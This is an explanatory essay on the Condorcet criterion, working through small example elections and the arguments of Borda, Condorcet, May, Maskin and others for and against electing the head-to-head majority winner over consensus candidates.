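# Should the head-to-head majority winner always be elected? The Condorcet criterion and the case for consensus candidates

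## What the Condorcet criterion requires, and three elections that test it

The Condorcet criterion is a standard for judging voting rules that pick a single winner. It requires a rule to elect the candidate who would beat every rival in a two-way majority vote, whenever such a candidate exists. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician and political philosopher. The criterion amounts to ordinary majority rule when there are only two candidates, but it is contested when there are three or more, because several common rules, including the one used in most United States elections, sometimes elect someone else.

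Defenders of the criterion often recommend it as a way of electing compromise candidates in divided electorates. Critics point to elections where it does the opposite, because the candidate who would beat every rival splits the voters into admirers and opponents, while another candidate, acceptable to nearly everyone, loses. Some of these critics would instead count the places that candidates take in voters' rankings. Others would count how strongly voters feel, or would share power between groups through lotteries and conditional agreements. A last group has the opposite objection, that a winner needs solid first-choice support, which compromise candidates often lack.

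### Rankings and head-to-head contests

The criterion requires ranked ballots, on which each voter lists the candidates from best to worst without ties. A ballot written A > B > C ranks A first, B second and C last. A head-to-head (or pairwise) contest compares two candidates by counting how many voters rank each above the other, which shows how a vote between just those two would go. Three candidates make three contests, four make six and ten make forty-five, but one set of rankings settles them all without separate votes.

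A Condorcet winner is a candidate who wins every head-to-head contest. There is never more than one, because two of them would have to beat each other. The Condorcet criterion requires a voting rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A Condorcet loser is a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest.

If more than half of the voters rank the same candidate first, that candidate has a first-choice majority and is always the Condorcet winner, because those voters prefer the candidate to every rival. But a Condorcet winner does not need a first-choice majority. In Condorcet's own first example, from his *Essai* of 1785 (translated by Barnett in *The French Connection*), 23 of 60 voters rank A first, 19 rank B first and 18 rank C first. C has the fewest first choices but beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, because all 42 voters who rank A or B first rank C second.

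Some elections have no Condorcet winner. Condorcet found this too, by keeping the same first choices and rearranging the lower places:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | A > B > C |
| 17 | B > C > A |
| 2 | B > A > C |
| 10 | C > A > B |
| 8 | C > B > A |

Here 33 of the 60 voters prefer A to B and 42 prefer B to C, yet 35 prefer C to A. The majorities form a cycle, even though each voter ranks the candidates in a consistent order. No candidate beats both of the others, so the criterion does not apply.

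### The main voting rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes some two dozen rules, and a handful matter most to this dispute. Under plurality, each voter names one candidate and whoever has the most votes wins, even with far less than half. Under instant-runoff voting, which Americans call ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates and their first choices are counted. If nobody has a majority, the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out and those ballots go to the next choice on each. This repeats until someone has a majority.

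A scoring rule gives fixed points for each place in a ranking and elects the candidate with the highest total. The Borda count is the scoring rule with equal steps between places, such as 2, 1 and 0 points for three candidates or 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four. Plurality is also a scoring rule, with one point for first place and none for the others.

Approval voting and score voting do not use rankings. In approval voting, each voter approves any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. In score voting, also known as range voting, each voter rates every candidate on a numerical scale, and the candidate with the highest total or average wins. Both let a voter treat two candidates as equals, which a strict ranking forbids. Score voting also gives some measure of how much a voter prefers one candidate to another.

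Condorcet methods elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and differ in how they resolve cycles. Minimax, for instance, elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest, while Black's method falls back on the Borda count. In Condorcet's cycle above, both would elect B, whose only defeat is a narrow one against A.

### Borda, Condorcet and the summer of 1784

The quarrel over these rules began in the Paris Academy of Sciences, which chose its candidates for membership by vote and had long worried about how to do so. Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a mathematician and naval officer, and Condorcet, the Academy's Permanent Secretary, were in opposing scientific and political camps there. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, reconstructs the sequence from the Academy's records. On 14 July 1784 Condorcet announced a book that would apply probability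 theory to majority decisions. Two referees reported on it only three days later, which makes Brian suspect that Condorcet wrote the report himself. On 21 July Borda read his own paper on elections and claimed that he had presented its ideas to the Academy in 1770.

No historian has found a trace of that earlier paper. Condorcet did not want his book delayed, so he arranged for Borda's text to go into the volume of proceedings then in press, the volume for 1781. Much of the literature therefore dates Borda's paper three years too early.

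In *On elections by ballot*, Borda argues against plurality with an example of 21 voters. Eight rank A first, 7 rank B first and 6 rank C first, and all 13 voters who do not choose A rank A last. Plurality elects A, even though B and C would each beat A by 13 to 8, which makes A the Condorcet loser. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust each other and then lose to a third, weaker than either. He proposed awarding points by place on each ballot, the rule now called the Borda count.

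Condorcet agreed with the complaint but rejected Borda's remedy. His 1785 book discusses the proposal of an unnamed "celebrated Geometer" and gives an example in which Borda's points fail to elect the candidate who beats each of the others. Brian finds no evidence of the debate that some later writers have imagined between the two men. Borda worked on the arithmetic of votes and Condorcet on the probability that a majority judges correctly, and neither seems to have answered the other in person. Their disagreement is still open, and three small elections show where it matters.

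### Election 1: the compromise beats everyone

The first comes from Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, a short defence of the criterion. They give percentages, which work equally well as 100 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | Red > Purple > Blue |
| 25 | Purple > Red > Blue |
| 30 | Blue > Purple > Red |

The colours stand for positions on a political spectrum, with Purple between the two extremes. Purple beats Red by 55 to 45, and both beat Blue by 70 to 30. Purple is therefore the Condorcet winner and Blue the Condorcet loser. Nobody ranks Purple last, and 30 voters rank Red last.

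Plurality nonetheless elects Red, with 45 first choices. Instant-runoff voting also elects Red. Purple has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first, and all 25 of those ballots transfer to Red, who then defeats Blue by 70 to 30. Red would lose head-to-head only to Purple, but instant-runoff voting eliminates Purple before the two can face each other.

### Election 2: the compromise loses to the majority's favourite

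| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 51 | A > B > C |
| 49 | C > B > A |

A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C, each by 51 to 49. A is the Condorcet winner and about as clear an example as one could build of a polarising winner, meaning one whom a large group ranks first and most of the rest rank last or nearly last. B is the second choice of all 100 voters. C is the Condorcet loser despite being the first choice of 49 voters, so a candidate can lose every contest and still have many supporters.

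The rankings do not show whether B is a consensus candidate, one whom nearly all voters find acceptable. The 51 may consider B almost as good as A or barely better than C, and their ballots would be the same either way. The objection to electing A depends on the first possibility, in which A's supporters would give up very little by accepting B and A's opponents would gain a great deal. In the second, B is only a lesser evil to everyone.

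### Election 3: the candidate whom nobody ranks last beats no one

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 33 | A > B > D > C |
| 33 | A > C > D > B |
| 33 | B > C > D > A |

With four candidates there are six contests, and each of them ends 66 to 33:

| Contest | Winner | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | 66–33 |
| A against C | A | 66–33 |
| A against D | A | 66–33 |
| B against C | B | 66–33 |
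| B against D | B | 66–33 |
| C against D | C | 66–33 |

D comes third on every ballot and so is no voter's last choice, while A, B and C are each the last choice of 33 voters. D still loses to each of them by two to one, because the only voters who prefer D to a given opponent are the third who rank that opponent last. That third is different in each contest, so these groups never add up to a majority for D.

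Suppose each voter approves of everyone but their last choice. Under approval voting, D would then receive 99 approvals and A, B and C only 66 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that approval voting can elect a Condorcet loser, as it does here. Electing D has some appeal, even though two voters in three prefer A to D, and the same proportion prefer B to D and C to D.

### How well placed can a candidate who beats no one be?

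Election 3 needs four candidates because of a limit on how high a Condorcet loser can stand in the voters' rankings. A simple count gives this limit.

A candidate X who loses every head-to-head contest has, on average, more than half of their rivals ranked above them. With *n* voters and *m* candidates, X has *m* − 1 rivals, and each rival stands above X on more than *n*/2 ballots. Across all ballots, rivals therefore appear above X more than (*m* − 1) × *n*/2 times. Dividing by *n* gives an average of more than (*m* − 1)/2 rivals above X per ballot.

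A candidate who is everyone's second choice has exactly one rival above them on each ballot. Such a candidate can lose every contest only if 1 is greater than (*m* − 1)/2. This is true only when *m* is less than 3, so it can happen only in a two-candidate race, where second place is last place. In Election 2, for example, B loses to A but defeats C. If the two groups of voters had been equal in size, B would have tied with both rivals, which is the worst possible result for a universal second choice among three candidates.

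In a three-candidate election, a Condorcet loser must have more than one rival ranked above them on the average ballot. A candidate whom nobody ranks last never has more than one rival above them, so a Condorcet loser must be somebody's last choice. More voters must also rank the Condorcet loser last than first, as they do with Blue in Election 1 (70 last, 30 first) and C in Election 2 (51 last, 49 first).

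With four candidates, the average number of rivals ranked above a Condorcet loser must exceed one and a half. Coming third on every ballot gives an average of two, so D in Election 3 can lose every contest without ever coming last. A somewhat stronger candidate can too. Suppose three of nine voters rank D second, one each below A, B and C, and the other six rank D third, with each pair of rivals above D on two ballots. Each rival is then above D on five ballots, so D loses every contest 5 to 4 with no last places. But a Condorcet loser among four who is never last must come third on more than half of the ballots.

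A candidate who beats no one must have an average rank in the lower half of the field. This limits the objection that the criterion rejects a widely liked candidate who beats no one, at least if being liked means being ranked high. The limit doesn't apply if being liked means being acceptable. A voter may find nine candidates out of ten acceptable, and in a large field every voter could approve of a Condorcet loser.

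The same count explains why the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser. Borda showed in his paper that the points a candidate gets from places equal the votes that candidate would get across all the head-to-head contests. A Condorcet loser gets less than half of the votes in every contest, so its total is below average and it can never come top. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) credits Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976) with the theorem that no other scoring rule offers this guarantee. It also cites a calculation for three candidates and 101 voters in which plurality elects the Condorcet loser, where one exists, with a probability of 4.7 per cent. Excluding the Condorcet loser and electing the Condorcet winner are separate standards. Lahiri (2025) notes in *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* that plurality fails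 both. The Borda count and instant-runoff voting fail only the second. An instant-runoff winner has always beaten at least one rival, in the last round of the count, so it cannot be a Condorcet loser, but Election 1 shows the method passing over Purple.

### Where majority rule ends and Condorcet's extension begins

Under the Condorcet criterion, the compromise candidate wins Election 1 and loses Elections 2 and 3, but the three elections don't all test the same principle. In Election 1, no candidate has a first-choice majority, so a further rule has to decide what the majority wants. Plurality, instant-runoff voting and the head-to-head count give different answers. Anyone who thinks Red should have won that election instead of Purple is disputing Condorcet's answer in particular.

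In the other two elections, A is the first choice of a majority, with 51 of 100 voters in Election 2 and 66 of 99 in Election 3. Foley and Maskin point out that such a candidate wins under plurality, instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods alike. The Borda count also elects A in both elections, although Barnett observes that it does not always elect a candidate with a first-choice majority. Objecting to A's election therefore means objecting to majority rule itself, not only to Condorcet's extension of it to many candidates.

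Kenneth May, an American mathematician, proved in 1952 that when there are two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and turns a tie into a win for whichever option gains a supporter. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi 2021) gives the exact conditions. The theorem does not by itself settle Election 2, which has three options. But suppose C withdraws from that election. Of the 100 voters, 51 prefer A to B. A critic who wants B to win the three-way race must either elect B in the two-way race too, which means giving up majority rule in the one setting where May's theorem supports it, or accept that whether A or B wins depends on whether C runs, even though a majority ranks C last.

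## The majoritarian case for electing the head-to-head winner

The case for the Condorcet criterion starts from two-candidate elections, where hardly anyone disputes majority rule, and extends the same reasoning to larger fields. May's theorem covers the two-candidate part. It concerns any rule that takes voters' preferences between two candidates and returns a winner or a tie, and its three conditions are, more exactly:

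- Anonymity: if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same. No voter counts for more than another.
- Neutrality: if every voter swaps the two candidates on the ballot, the result swaps too. Neither candidate starts with an advantage.
- Positive responsiveness: if a candidate is winning or tied and one more voter comes over to that candidate, the candidate wins outright.

Majority rule meets all three conditions, and Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, give a short proof that no other rule does. For example, suppose 51 of 100 voters prefer A and 49 prefer B, but a rule lets B win or tie. By anonymity and neutrality, the rule must also let A win or tie whenever 49 prefer A and 51 prefer B. Now suppose two of A's supporters switch to B, producing that 49–51 split. By positive responsiveness, B must now win outright. This contradicts the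 requirement that A win or tie, so the candidate preferred by 51 voters must win. If the voters split 50–50, exchanging the candidates leaves the split unchanged, so the result must be a tie.

Real institutions drop some of these conditions. A company gives more votes to larger shareholders, which breaks anonymity, and a constitution that requires two-thirds support for an amendment breaks neutrality by favouring the status quo. Neither departure has much appeal when equal citizens choose between two people for an office. But the theorem assumes that a ballot shows only which candidate a voter prefers, so it doesn't cover rules that take account of how strongly voters feel. It also doesn't cover elections with three candidates.

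### Darlington's three steps

*Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (Darlington, 2017) tries to close both gaps. It first dismisses the rival standards that conflict with the Condorcet criterion, then observes that the criterion follows "almost automatically" if majority rule is the only acceptable rule for two candidates, and finally defends that rule against systems that use ratings.

The majoritarian case against rating methods relies on examples in which 98 of 99 voters prefer the losing candidate to the winner. Under score voting with a scale from 0 to 99, suppose 98 voters rate A one point above B, while the last voter gives A 0 and B 99. B wins by one point. Majority judgment, which elects the candidate with the highest median grade, can produce the same result. On a six-point scale, suppose 49 voters give A a 2 and B a 1, another 49 give A a 6 and B a 5, and one voter gives A a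 3 and B a 4. B wins because its median grade is 4, while A's is 3.

A supporter of score voting could accept the first result, because the lone voter reports a far larger difference than anyone else. The majority judgment result is much harder to defend. Every voter there sees a difference of one grade, so strength of feeling gives no reason to side with one voter against 98.

Darlington also reports simulations in which voters are spread along a left-right line in a bell curve, candidate A stands at the exact centre, and voters give lower ratings to candidates farther from them. With samples of 95 voters and B half a standard deviation from the centre, majority rule picked A while median ratings picked B in 1,532 of 10,000 trials, and the reverse happened in 94. This is decent evidence that majority rule finds the centre more reliably than medians do. It has little bearing on Election 2,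 where the voters form two opposed camps and what counts as the best candidate is in dispute.

Darlington dismisses several standards, including the demand that a loser's withdrawal should never change the winner. Most of the others concern voters who gain by staying at home or leaving their ballots incomplete, and districts that merge. Darlington's example against the withdrawal standard is a league of three teams in which each pair plays nine games. A beats B in all nine, B beats C in all nine, and C beats A 5–4. A has 13 wins and looks like the champion. If the league then suspends B and discards its games, C becomes champion. Darlington argues that B's games remain good evidence about A and C, whether or not B can take the title.

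### Spoilers and irrelevant candidates

The weak point in this argument is the phrase "almost automatically", because someone could accept majority rule for two candidates and still think a choice among three calls for different rules. A principle that Holliday and Pacuit call immunity to spoilers supplies the missing step. Under this principle, if A would win without C in the race, A beats C head-to-head, and C does not win, then A should still win when C runs.

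This principle and majority rule for two candidates together imply the Condorcet criterion for any rule that always names exactly one winner. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner among three candidates, but the rule elects B. Without C, A would have beaten B by majority rule. A therefore loses only because C ran, even though A beats C and C also loses, which the principle forbids. The same reasoning excludes C as the winner. If the rule elects someone other than A from four candidates, removing another loser besides A leaves three candidates, from whom the rule must elect A, so the principle is violated again. The same step extends the result to larger fields.

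Supporters of B in Election 2 therefore face the dilemma already described over C's withdrawal. The argument applies with equal force to Election 3, where a rule that elects D must either let some losing candidate spoil the election for A or elect D in a two-way race that A wins by 66 votes to 33.

Holliday and Pacuit also ask what a rule should do in a cycle. They add positive involvement to May's conditions and a slightly weaker form of immunity to spoilers. Positive involvement means that an extra voter who ranks a winning candidate first should never make that candidate lose. They prove that any three-candidate rule meeting these and some less controversial technical conditions must choose from among the minimax winners, which leaves only B in Condorcet's 60-voter cycle. With four candidates, many more rules look reasonable. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025)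 derives a rule for that case from the idea that the winner should be as close as possible to beating everyone. For five or more candidates, it proposes electing whoever has the most head-to-head wins and breaking ties in favour of the candidate with the smallest loss.

Foley and Maskin make a similar argument with Election 1, which they call Scenario 1. In their Scenario 2, the 30 voters who ranked Blue > Purple > Red now rank Purple > Red > Blue, and nobody else changes. Everyone now places Blue last, and Purple has 55 first choices against 45 for Red, so Purple should surely win. No voter has changed their mind between Purple and Red, so if Purple deserves to win in Scenario 2, Red cannot deserve to win in Scenario 1. Blue has an even weaker claim in Scenario 1, with 30 first choices and no second choices, so Purple should win there too.

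The same argument works against B, the compromise candidate in Election 2. Suppose the 49 voters who rank C first move C to the bottom, so that they rank B > A > C. All 100 voters now rank C last, and A has 51 first choices to B's 49. If A should win this election, B should not win the original.

The premise here is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the economist Kenneth Arrow made central to voting theory in 1951. In Foley and Maskin's version, a choice between two serious candidates should depend only on how voters rank those two. Darlington appears to reject this principle, but the conflict is smaller than it looks because Darlington's league is a cycle, with no Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, and so still wins if any of the losers withdraw.

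Maskin, one of the leading defenders of the Condorcet criterion, has also raised a more serious doubt. In a separate paper, Maskin (2022) argues that Arrow's condition is stricter than it needs to be to prevent spoilers, and that it makes a rule insensitive to how strongly voters feel. Maskin weakens the condition, keeps May's conditions and adds a mild consistency requirement. With these modest changes, the only rule that meets all the conditions is the Borda count, the Condorcet criterion's oldest rival. Scenarios 1 and 2 cannot decide between the two, since the Borda count also elects Purple in both.

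### The rule that works for the widest range of electorates

Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, offer a different kind of argument. They start with five conditions: anonymity, neutrality, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the Pareto property (if every voter prefers X to Y, Y should not win while X is available) and decisiveness (there should be one clear winner). With three or more candidates, no rule meets all five for every possible set of rankings. Majority rule, by which they mean electing the Condorcet winner, fails decisiveness when there is a cycle. The Borda count and plurality fail independence, as they show with 100 voters:

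| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 47 | X > Y > Z > W |
| 49 | Y > Z > X > W |
| 4 | W > X > Y > Z |

X beats both Y and Z by 51 to 49 and W by 96 to 4. The Borda count elects Y, with 245 points to X's 198. If Z withdraws, X beats Y by 147 to 145, although Z was never close to winning and no voter has changed how they rank X against Y. Plurality also elects Y, but if W withdraws, X has 51 first choices and wins.

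Since every rule fails somewhere, Dasgupta and Maskin ask how often each one works. They consider restricted sets of rankings, which they call domains. A domain might exclude rankings that make no political sense, such as one that puts a far-right candidate second to a left-wing favourite. They prove that if any voting rule meets all five conditions on some domain, majority rule meets them there too. And for any rule that differs from majority rule on a domain where majority rule works, there is some other domain where majority rule meets the conditions and that rule does not. (Both results assume a large electorate, so that exact ties are negligible.)

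Dasgupta and Maskin's later paper, *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (2020), adds the condition that voters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. No rule other than majority rule can then meet all the conditions on any domain.

These theorems apply to Elections 2 and 3. The kinds of ballots cast in those elections cannot produce a cycle, however many voters cast each kind, so majority rule meets all the conditions there. Any rule that elects B in Election 2 or D in Election 3 must violate at least one condition. Critics generally know which condition they would give up. Supporters of the Borda count reject independence, and supporters of score voting deny that rankings contain all the relevant information. The robustness theorem also compares domains without accounting for how likely each is to arise, so it cannot show that majority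 rule works more often in practice.

### Majorities with a complaint

A simpler argument is that the Condorcet winner is, by definition, the only candidate whose election leaves no majority wishing that someone else had won. If Red wins Election 1, 55 of the 100 voters can object that they would all rather have had Purple. No majority could make the same objection to a Purple victory, because no other candidate is preferred to Purple by a majority.

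Electing B in Election 2 gives 51 voters a complaint, because they all prefer A. Electing D in Election 3 would give three groups of 66 voters a complaint, because one group prefers A to D, another prefers B to D and the third prefers C to D. Every voter belongs to two of these groups. If A wins either election, the opponents may be bitterly disappointed, but they cannot name a replacement whom a majority would prefer to A.

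So the complaint argument holds in both elections, though it depends only on how many voters have a complaint, not on how serious each complaint is. Someone who thinks a large loss for a few can matter more than a small loss for many will not find the count conclusive. In a cycle the argument gives no guidance, because every possible winner leaves some majority with a complaint.

Defenders also say that majority rule lets the most people have their way. With two candidates, siding with the larger group satisfies more voters. The argument works equally well in Elections 2 and 3, where A has a first-choice majority. It is weaker in Election 1, the kind of election defenders like to cite, because Purple is the favourite of only 25 voters and Red of 45. To favour Purple, a defender has to compare the candidates two at a time and say that more people have their way with Purple than with Red. That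 comparison is fair, but it makes this the same argument as the one about complaints.

### Majorities that are probably right

Condorcet's own argument was that majorities tend to find the truth. In his jury theorem, a group decides a question that has a correct answer, each member is more likely than not to be right, and the members judge independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

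Suppose each voter is right 60 per cent of the time. Three voters are all right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, the figure is about 98 per cent. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

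For several candidates, Condorcet treated a ranking as a set of separate judgements, one for each pair, each correct with the same probability *p*. The odds that one judgement is right are then *r* = *p*/(1 − *p*). The economist H. Peyton Young showed in 1988 that if all rankings were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that a ranking is the true one is proportional to *r* raised to the number of pairwise votes that agree with it. The most likely ranking is therefore the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle this is B > C > A, which agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise votes.

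If there is a Condorcet winner, the most likely ranking always puts that candidate first. If a ranking places anyone else above the Condorcet winner, moving the Condorcet winner to the top makes the ranking more likely, because every pair whose order changes then matches the majority's preference.

The candidate at the top of the likeliest ranking is not always the candidate most likely to be best, however. Suppose 51 voters rank A > B > C and 49 rank B > C > A. A beats both rivals by 51 to 49, while B beats C by 100 to 0. The ranking A > B > C agrees with 202 pairwise votes, more than any other. But two other rankings come close, and both put B first: B > A > C agrees with 200 votes and B > C > A with 198. The other ranking with A on top, A > C > B, agrees with only 102. The relative chances of being the best candidate are therefore:

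- A: *r*²⁰² + *r*¹⁰²
- B: *r*²⁰⁰ + *r*¹⁹⁸

If each judgement is right 60 per cent of the time, A is about one and a half times as likely as B to be the best, but if each is right only 52 per cent of the time, B is more likely by about the same factor. The two are equally likely to be the best when each judgement is right roughly 56 per cent of the time.

B is also the Borda winner in this example, and Young showed why. When voters are barely better than chance, *r* is close to 1, and a ranking's likelihood rises almost in proportion to the number of votes that agree with it. When we add up the likelihoods of all the rankings that put A first, the votes between the other candidates cancel out, because each order of those candidates appears equally often. This leaves A's total vote across A's contests, which is A's Borda score. Condorcet's reasoning thus supports his criterion if the aim is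 to find the likeliest ranking, but it can support the Borda count if the aim is to find the best candidate and the voters are unreliable.

A is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner in Elections 2 and 3, so the split between the two methods does not matter there. The larger problem is that neither election seems to fit the assumptions of the jury theorem. In Election 2, 51 voters report one ranking and 49 report its exact reverse. If voters were making independent mistakes about a shared question, some would place B first and others would place B last, but nobody does either. The ballots look like those of two groups that want different things. Election 3, with its three uniform blocs, looks much the same. Of all the arguments for the Condorcet criterion, the argument from correctness applies least to polarised electorates.

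### Is the head-to-head winner a compromise?

The claim that the Condorcet winner is a natural compromise comes from a theorem that the Scottish economist Duncan Black published in 1948. The theorem assumes that the candidates can be ordered along a line, usually from left to right, and that every voter has single-peaked preferences, meaning that they like candidates less the further those candidates are from their favourite in either direction. Under these conditions, the Condorcet winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites.

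Foley and Maskin prove that the median voter's favourite beats every rival head-to-head. Let X be that favourite, and take any rival to the right of X. Every voter whose favourite is X or someone to the left of X prefers X to that rival, because the rival lies further away in the same direction. Those voters make up more than half of the electorate, so X wins. By the same reasoning, X beats every rival to the left.

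In Election 1 the candidates' order is Red, Purple, Blue. Counting from Red's end, the first 45 voters favour Red and the next 25 favour Purple, so the middle of the electorate falls among Purple's supporters. Foley and Maskin see electing the head-to-head winner as a remedy for polarisation in the United States. In their view, moderate candidates could often beat more extreme ones one-on-one but have little chance under plurality, runoffs or instant-runoff voting, where both parties' loyal voters put their own nominee first.

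Election 2 also satisfies Black's conditions, with the candidates in the order A, B, C. The first 51 voters from A's end all favour A, so the median voter is one of A's supporters. By Black's theorem, A therefore wins, even though A is at one end of the line and B is in the middle. The median voter's favourite need not be a compromise candidate. If a majority ranks a candidate at one extreme first, Condorcet voting elects that candidate, as plurality does.

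The theorem does not apply to Election 3. On a single line, only the two candidates at the ends can be anyone's last choice, but A, B and C are each ranked last by 33 voters. A is still the Condorcet winner, because single-peaked preferences are only one way of guaranteeing that there is one. Dasgupta and Maskin describe another that does not depend on moderation. If no voter ranks a particular candidate second among three, a cycle is impossible apart from ties. In the French presidential election of 2002, polls suggested that nearly every voter ranked the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last among the three main contenders. Dasgupta and Maskin remark that such polarisation is good for majority rule, whether or not it is good for France.

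### Does any one majority choose the winner?

Some critics deny that the criterion represents "the majority". In Election 1, the majority for Purple over Red consists of the Purple and Blue voters, while the majority for Purple over Blue consists of the Purple and Red voters. Only 25 voters belong to both. No single group of more than half the voters prefers Purple to both rivals, and the critics see no reason why winning with a different coalition against each rival should count for more than, say, a high average ranking. They can also cite evidence from behavioural economics that people's preference between two options sometimes changes with what else is on offer. The result for Purple against Red inferred from a three-way ballot might therefore differ from the result of a real two-way vote.

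The best reply goes back to complaints. A defender does not have to believe that the majority has a single will. If Red wins, 55 voters prefer Purple, and it hardly matters to them that a different group would have prevailed against Blue. The criterion also does not need to predict a two-way vote, because the rankings record what voters think when they consider all the candidates, as they must in the actual election. This reply shows that overruling a majority needs a justification, but it does not rule out a good enough one. Critics who weigh strength of feeling or average rank claim to have one.

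The objection about shifting coalitions also does not support the compromise candidates in Elections 2 and 3. The same 51 voters back A in both of A's head-to-head contests in Election 2, and the same 66 voters back A in all three of A's contests in Election 3.

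## The case for counting places in the ranking

A majority ranks A first in both Election 2 and Election 3, so anyone who wants another winner has to explain why that majority should be overruled. One reason is that head-to-head results don't reflect how high or low each voter ranks a candidate. If A wins Election 2, 51 voters get their first choice and 49 get their last, whereas all 100 get their second choice if B wins. A scoring rule counts these differences by giving candidates points for their place on every ballot. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) reports a swing towards Borda's version in recent years and singles out the work of the mathematician Donald Saari.

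### Why equal steps?

Borda gave two reasons for awarding points in equal steps. A voter who ranks three candidates doesn't indicate that the gap between first and second is larger than the gap between second and third, so the points should treat the gaps as equal. And since all voters are equal, a given place should be worth the same on every ballot. De Grazia (1953), who translates Borda's memoir in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*, describes its aim as a just majority system. Borda proposed reaching it either by awarding points for places or by holding a separate vote on each pair of candidates and adding up the votes. The totals agree, but Borda preferred points because separate votes become unwieldy with many candidates.

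Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, strengthens this argument from ignorance. He imagines an observer who has no prior information that distinguishes candidates X, Y and Z. If a voter ranks Z between X and Y, the observer should expect that voter to see a larger difference between X and Y than if Z were above or below both. With Z in the middle, the gap between X and Y covers the whole range of the voter's opinions, and otherwise it covers only part. Maskin therefore lets the result between X and Y depend on how many candidates each voter places between them.

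Suppose 45 voters rank X > Z > Y and 55 rank Y > X > Z. The Borda count gives X 145 points, Y 110 and Z 45, so X wins even though 55 voters rank Y first. If the 45 instead rank X > Y > Z, Y wins by 155 to 145, although no voter has changed their preference between X and Y. Maskin reads the original ballots as evidence that the 45 care more about the difference between X and Y.

That evidence shows only that some gaps are probably larger than others. Maskin derives equal steps from the theorem's other conditions. Deriving them directly requires a stronger assumption, for instance that each of a voter's three opinions is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best, middle and worst then average ¾, ½ and ¼. If voters typically like two candidates and dread the third, the step down to last place should be the larger one.

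### A fourth candidate changes the winner

With 2, 1 and 0 points, Election 2 gives A 102 points, B 100 and C 98. The Borda count therefore agrees with the Condorcet criterion, but only just. Now suppose a candidate D enters and everyone ranks D third:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 51 | A > B > D > C |
| 49 | C > B > D > A |

With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, A gets 153, B 200, C 147 and D 100. B has gone from two points behind A to 47 ahead, although no voter has changed their mind about A, B or C. This happens because A's opponents rank D between B and A, while A's supporters rank nobody between them.

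With *m* candidates, first place earns *m* − 1 points and second place earns *m* − 2. Suppose a share *p* of the voters rank A first, the rest rank A last, and everyone ranks B second. A averages *p*(*m* − 1) points per ballot and B averages *m* − 2, so B overtakes A only if *p* is below (*m* − 2)/(*m* − 1).

| Candidates | B overtakes A if A's share is below |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50 per cent |
| 4 | 66.7 per cent |
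| 5 | 75 per cent |
| 10 | 88.9 per cent |

B can beat A despite a larger majority for A if A's opponents rank B first instead of second. The limit then becomes (*m* − 1)/*m*, or two-thirds with three candidates. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2019) compares how large a group must be to ensure that one of its favourites wins with how large it must be to block the candidates it likes least. Rules that make the first easy usually make the second easy too. The Borda count is one of three exceptions, giving majorities relatively little power but allowing a lot of blocking power. Kondratev and Nesterov recommend all three for protecting minorities.

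Everyone's second choice, B, does not always need such protection. A rival stands above B only on ballots that rank the rival first, so B loses head-to-head only to a rival whom a majority rank first. In *Selecting a voting method*, Saari (2022) gives an example with five actors and 100 voters, all of whom rank Smith second. The other four actors are the first choices of 40, 29, 21 and 10 voters, so Smith beats each of them head-to-head and also wins the Borda count. Because Smith has no first-choice votes, plurality puts Smith last and instant-runoff voting eliminates Smith at once. The Borda count and the Condorcet criterion disagree about everyone's second choice only when more than half of the voters share a favourite.

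### What the length of the list should matter for

The philosopher Michael Dummett, who supported the Borda count, thought it proper that adding candidates could change the winner. On this view, the number of candidates a voter ranks between two others roughly measures how strongly the voter prefers one to the other, and a longer list makes the measure more precise. In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005), Mathias Risse accepts that supporters of Borda are entitled to this defence.

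But the result depends on where voters rank the new candidates, and they may not rank them where they would be informative. Suppose D resembles C instead, so that 51 voters rank A > B > C > D and 49 rank C > D > B > A. The totals are now C 198, A 153, B 151 and D 98. C wins, although 51 voters prefer both A and B to C. Similarly, D would instead win Election 3, with 495 points to A's 462, if four more candidates entered and every voter ranked them just below D.

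Dummett's defence works best when the listed candidates are roughly a fair sample of the possible ones. If D is almost a copy of B, D's place between B and A doesn't show how much the 49 voters dislike A. Parties also choose whom to nominate, and Crooked Timber's *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) objects that they could keep adding candidates for advantage. Even if no party does this, B, the compromise candidate, wins the four-way version of Election 2 on weak evidence. B beats A because everyone prefers B to D, which is hardly a reason for A's supporters to give way.

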